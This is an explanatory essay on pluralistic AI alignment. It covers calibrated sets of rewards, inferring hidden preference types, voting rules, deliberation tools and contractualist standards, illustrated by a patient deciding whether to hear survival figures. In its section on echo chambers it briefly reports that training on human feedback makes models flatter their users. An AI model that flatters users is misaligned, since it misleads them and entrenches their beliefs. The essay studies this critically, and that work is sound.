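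Matching a population's distribution is useful for predicting how people will answer a survey, but it does little to help a patient who gets the wrong answer by chance. Steering does best in the table if the assistant knows what the patient wants. If the assistant has to guess and is right for a share a of each group, the average value is 0.495 + 0.505a. Guessing beats giving everyone C only if the assistant is right more than 89% of the time, so asking the patient would be safer.

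Sorensen and colleagues also measured how much language models' answers to international opinion polls differed from people's, before and after the models were trained to be helpful. On their scale, 0 means identical distributions. The distance between Google's Gemma model and American respondents rose from 0.36 to 0.52, and distances also rose for every other model they tested on these polls. But even before this training, the models did not match people's answers closely. Japanese respondents were only 0.26 from American respondents, which is closer than Gemma was.

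Keeping any of the disagreement is a mistake when it comes only from careless answers. Saravanan and colleagues propose a rule with two thresholds. If many people would decline to choose between two answers, the learner should ask for more information or abstain. If few would decline but people persistently disagree, it should personalise. Otherwise, it should treat the disagreement as noise. The learner needs repeated questions and a "no preference" option to tell these cases apart.

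### Several rewards in place of one

A learner can keep conflicting values without knowing who holds them. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train a small set of reward functions and give each one a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the rewards that favour one answer equals the share of people who favour it. The error to minimise is

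average over pairs of (weight of rewards favouring y − share of people favouring y)²

In the bad-news example, two rewards are enough to reproduce all three splits exactly. One ranks A over C over B, with a weight of 0.55, and the other ranks C over B over A, with a weight of 0.45. The single fitted Bradley–Terry reward predicts that 37% of people prefer A to C instead of 55%.

The set doesn't have to grow with the population. If a developer could draw k people at random and copy their rewards, the expected squared error on any comparison would be at most 1/(4k). With 25 rewards, the typical error would be at most 10 percentage points. In practice, though, nobody can observe a person's whole reward function. Halpern and colleagues also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt when the developer knows how people split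 on every comparison.

They therefore build the set one reward at a time. They train the first reward model to predict the share of annotators who chose each answer. They then train the next on the remaining error, readjust the weights, and repeat. This requires several people's judgments of the same pair, which rules out most preference datasets.

Halpern and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. On new prompts, sets of only two to four rewards usually matched people's splits better than any single reward could if it always backed one answer outright. Expanding a set beyond about six rewards helped little. The rewards in a set also ranked new answers differently from one another.

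The experiments compare several rewards with a weak baseline, a single reward that always backs one answer and so can't predict a 55–45 split. A single Bradley–Terry reward doesn't have this limit because it can predict percentages. The experiments don't establish how much better several rewards are than a single Bradley–Terry reward.

A calibrated set may also contain rewards that match nobody's values. Suppose half of patients want frank figures when they ask about survival, and half want religious comfort when they ask about death. The splits don't show whether these are the same patients, so one reward in the set might favour both frankness and religious comfort even if no patient wants both. Halpern and colleagues accept this because anonymous comparisons can't reveal the true mixture. The mismatch does no harm if the assistant draws a new reward for each question, but if it follows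 one reward through a long conversation, it might suit nobody.

The method also reproduces mistakes. If all 100 observers preferred A but careless clicking produced the 55–45 split, the method would still have to give a total weight of 0.45 to rewards that favour C.

### Finding hidden types of people

If developers know which choices came from the same person, they can try to sort people into types. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) do this in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on people's comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. They train several copies of the model, one for each supposed type, and sort annotators among them much as Babeş-Vroman and colleagues sorted demonstrators by goal.

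Sorting is hard when there is little data per person. If each person makes only one comparison, a population evenly split over frankness looks the same as one in which everyone is indifferent.

Chidambaram and colleagues point out that a choice among three answers can distinguish these populations. Suppose the answers have frankness scores of 1, 0 and −1. Half of the people value frankness at +3 per point and half at −3, and each person chooses an answer with probability proportional to the exponential of its value to them.

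| Population | Most frank | Middle | Least frank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly split over frankness | 47.6% | 4.7% | 47.6% |
| Indifferent | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

When people choose among three answers, those with strong opposing tastes rarely choose the middle one, which an indifferent crowd would choose a third of the time. Chidambaram and colleagues use an earlier theorem from econometrics to show that one such choice per person is enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences. The proof assumes an unlimited number of people, rewards that are weighted sums of known features, and answers whose features vary enough.

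The improvement was modest with limited data. The researchers simulated people with three personality types, two of them exact opposites, and collected one choice from each person. The table shows how often the best available model for each type predicted that type's choices.

| Training | Type 1 | Type 2 (opposite of type 1) | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everybody | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
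| Types inferred from two-way choices | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Types inferred from three-way choices | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Types known, with much more data | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Three-way choices helped with the two opposite types, though they closed only part of the gap to the last row, and they did slightly worse on the third type.

More answers per person did not guarantee a large improvement either. In another simulation, based on opinion polls from four countries, each person made 32 choices between two options. Sorting people into types improved predictions for Britain and Pakistan by one to three percentage points, but made them slightly worse for Indonesia and Mexico. People's views overlap so much between countries that a single model may already predict most of their choices.

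### Fitting an assistant to one person

People may not fall into types. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* instead represents each person by a weighted mixture of shared reward functions. It cites a 2025 result by Shenfeld and colleagues that as few as ten comparisons can be enough to estimate a new person's weights.

In the same paper, Rachel Freedman uses this to keep up with changing values. Freedman imagines that the researchers who met at Dartmouth in 1956 to found the field of AI had succeeded and given a widely used system the values of their time. To avoid this, the developer would periodically ask new people some of the original questions and estimate those people's weights, without changing the shared rewards. This avoids most of the work of retraining, but the developer might have to learn new shared rewards if an entirely new moral concern arose.

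Personalisation could also produce echo chambers, in which each user hears only what they already believe. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) notes that training on human feedback already tends to make models flatter their users. Halpern and colleagues keep their sets of rewards small partly to limit the risk of echo chambers. Users would choose among a few broad viewpoints instead of getting one that matches all their prejudices. That may help with eccentric beliefs, but in a country with two hostile camps, two rewards would be enough to give each camp its own echo chamber.

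Limiting what the assistant adapts would help more. An assistant can let patients decide whether and how to hear survival figures without changing the figures to suit them. The limit is harder to set in politics, where choosing which facts to mention can be as partisan as making a false statement.

### Private answers and shared decisions

What an assistant tells one patient about a diagnosis usually has little effect on other patients. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that when an AI system has little effect on anyone but its user, people who disagree lose little by each using their own system. Answers like this can therefore differ from user to user.

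A decision that applies to everyone has to resolve the disagreement. Suppose a hospital wants to put one notice about the disease on the wall of its waiting room and has to decide whether to print the figures. Two reward functions with weights of 0.55 and 0.45 describe the disagreement accurately, but they don't determine what to print. Keeping both functions only postpones the choice of a rule for combining them, and the result depends on that rule. A wins under a majority vote, while C wins under both Borda's rule and a rule that protects the worst-off group.

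Postponing the resolution is still useful because the hospital can choose a rule openly, and use different rules for different decisions, instead of leaving the choice to whatever formula a developer used in training. It can also keep a record of the losing side's reasons. Xu and colleagues compare this to a court, which must issue one binding ruling but also publishes dissenting opinions that later courts can draw on.

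Freedman's system separates the two steps. A language model proposes several answers, a jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks one. The main rule is instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first places and passes its votes to those jurors' next choices, so adding a near-copy of an answer doesn't split its support. For the notice, the rule would choose A, which 55 people rank first. Freedman's experiments with simulated jurors from different centuries show that both the voting rule and the choice of jurors can substantially change the outcome. Anyone can inspect how the system resolves the disagreement, but someone still has to choose that method.

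Chidambaram and colleagues propose a different rule, which minimises the largest regret of any group. A group's regret is the average reward it would get from a model trained only for that group, minus what it gets from the shared model. A is best for the 55 but gives the 45 a regret of 1. C gives the 55 a regret of only 0.1 and the 45 none, so the rule favours C.

Unlike maximising the worst-off group's reward, this method doesn't require a zero point for each group, because adding 1 to all of a group's scores doesn't change its regret. It still depends on the scale of each group's scores, since doubling them doubles the group's regret. In the opinion-poll simulation, the worst-served country's regret was 1.73 with this method and 3.18 with a single model trained on everybody's choices.

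### The cost of finding the right average

Some developers will want a shared model that maximises the average reward across types. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows that DPO is not statistically consistent for this goal, meaning that it may not find such a model even with unlimited data. This is because DPO follows the Borda score instead of the average reward.

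A consistent method exists if someone of every type judges each pair of answers. Let dᵢ be how much more type i values answer y than answer z. If each of n types chooses according to its own Bradley–Terry model, then

P(all prefer y)/P(all prefer z) = exp(d₁ + … + dₙ)

Taking the logarithm of the ratio and dividing by n gives the average difference in value. Suppose one type values y more than z by 2, and the other values z more than y by 1, so the average difference is 0.5 in favor of y. The two types both choose y 23.7% of the time and both choose z 8.7% of the time. The logarithm of the ratio of these percentages is 1, and dividing by n = 2 gives the correct average of 0.5. Fitting one Bradley–Terry reward to all the votes would give only 0.30, because the logistic curve flattens for strong preferences.

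But the two types disagree on the remaining 68% of comparisons, and the consistent method throws these away. Shirali and colleagues prove that when there are more than three types, every consistent method that trains the model directly must throw away the comparisons on which types disagree. If ten types were all nearly indifferent, they would be unanimous on only about one pair in 500. The method also requires people to be somewhat unpredictable. If the 55 always chose A and the 45 always chose C, the two types would never agree on that pair and the method would learn nothing from it.

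In a test with three simulated types, who preferred long, short and medium-length text, the consistent method raised a language model's agreement with the true average from 67.4% to 71.7%. But the researchers drew new labels for each pair until all three types agreed, so the result doesn't include the effect of losing data. They suggest that training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores may be more practical. This uses all the comparisons, but the developer has to know the types and pay for the extra training.

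### Reaching a decision by talking

Every method so far chooses among answers that somebody has already written, but people who talk to each other can come up with a new one. If the only proposals for the notice were to print the figures or leave them out, a discussion might lead someone to suggest a line saying that staff will give the figures to anyone who asks.

AI systems can help with such discussions. Xu and colleagues give the example of the Habermas Machine, a mediator that Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues introduced in 2024. Members of a small group write their views on a political question, and a language model drafts statements that the group might share. The members criticise the leading draft, and the model revises it. Participants generally preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and their views often moved closer together.

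Deliberation does not remove the need to aggregate preferences. The Habermas Machine, for example, predicts how each member would rank its drafts, then combines the rankings with a voting rule to choose one. People can also agree for bad reasons, such as tiredness or vague wording. A group might unanimously support "honest and compassionate communication" and then split 55–45 over the notice.

Generative social choice, which Sara Fish and colleagues introduced in 2023, produces a short list of statements instead of a single one. A language model writes candidates, and the method selects a list that represents the population in proportion. Roughly, if the list has k statements, a group that makes up at least 1/k of the population and agrees on a statement is entitled to representation. Among the 100 observers, a group would need 50 members if the list had two statements and 34 if it had three,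 so the 45 would be entitled to representation only on the longer list. A list suits a report on what the public thinks, but if the hospital needs one notice, someone still has to choose from the list.

Developers have also consulted the public about rules for their models. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. The two organisations favoured principles with support across different opinion groups, then trained a model to follow them. In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge chatbot answers, compared their judgments with its written rules for its models, and revised some of the rules.

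These exercises let people respond to general principles, which are easier to debate than thousands of separate comparisons. But the companies chose the questions and the participants and decided what to do with the results, so the participants could only advise them.

### Who decides which views are acceptable?

A model that matched a population exactly would express hateful opinions as often as the population does. Sorensen and colleagues suggest allowing only reasonable answers, which they define as those with suggestive but inconclusive evidence or substantial public support. They would also add further restrictions for safety. A steerable model needs a similar limit on which viewpoints users may choose.

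Somebody has to decide for everyone which answers count as reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues suggest, among other options, polling people on this and requiring a minimum level of support. With a threshold of 20%, a view that 15% of people hold would be excluded, even if its holders could defend it well. A poll in 1956 might also have excluded moral views that most people now accept. Lowering the threshold protects such views but also admits a larger number of harmful ones. Experts could set the limits instead, but people would then disagree about which experts to choose.

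Halpern and colleagues propose a statistical filter that removes outliers, which they define as rewards that disagree with people far more often than the best possible single reward does. They prove that removing extreme outliers from a well-calibrated set adds only a limited amount of error. In the bad-news example, the reward for the 45 disagrees with a randomly chosen observer on 37% of comparisons, while the best possible reward disagrees on 30%, so the filter would keep the minority's reward. But the filter measures only how unusual a view is, so it could also keep a harmful view that is common. Halpern and colleagues add that a neutral answer or a refusal may be better than pluralism on some highly contested subjects.

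An Overton pluralistic model can also create false balance by presenting a fringe view as if it had as much support as the mainstream view. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, but note that language models struggled to express certainty accurately. Developers can reduce the problem by first separating questions of fact from questions of value. For example, observers who disagree about whether to tell a patient the survival rate are disagreeing about values, not about what the rate is.

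### Are preferences the wrong target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to both merging preferences and preserving them. In their view, people form preferences from reasons and values, often on the spot, and change them with the context or in response to social pressure. An accurate record of someone's choices can therefore miss what the person cares about.

People's responses also depend on which question the developer asks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking people whether they would enjoy a chatbot that could generate copyrighted stories. Most might say yes, but many of them would say no if asked whether such a chatbot should exist. Similarly, annotators who judge which answer is more helpful are applying the developer's standard, and may not want the answer they pick.

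Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow standards that suit their roles and that the people affected would negotiate. This is a form of contractualism, the view that rules get their authority from an agreement people could reasonably accept. For instance, a good assistant would admit when it doesn't know what a user wants, leave hard choices to the user, and refuse to harm others on the user's behalf. Preferences would still be useful evidence about these standards and about each user.

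The approach works well for the patient. The 55 and the 45 could both accept answer C, the rule that the assistant should mention that the figures exist and give them on request, without giving up their views of what a good answer would be. The assistant can also apply this rule to a patient whose preferences it has never observed.

Critics can reply that people disagree about standards as well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect it to be much easier to agree on principles than on a ranking of every possible outcome. That is plausible, but general principles are easy to accept partly because they leave the hard cases open. Where no agreement exists, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using the norms that people would hypothetically agree to, but much then depends on who predicts the agreement. Real negotiations are slow and favour people with more bargaining power. *Resource Rational Contractualism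 Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that AI systems use less demanding approximations to an ideal agreement when time or information is short, but an approximation may leave out people whose objections would have changed the result.

A learner that watches people would also have to work out the standards from their reactions. If one observer winces when a doctor gives frank figures and another nods, the learner can treat the reactions as evidence about what doctors should do rather than about what each observer would like to hear, but the two observers would still disagree.
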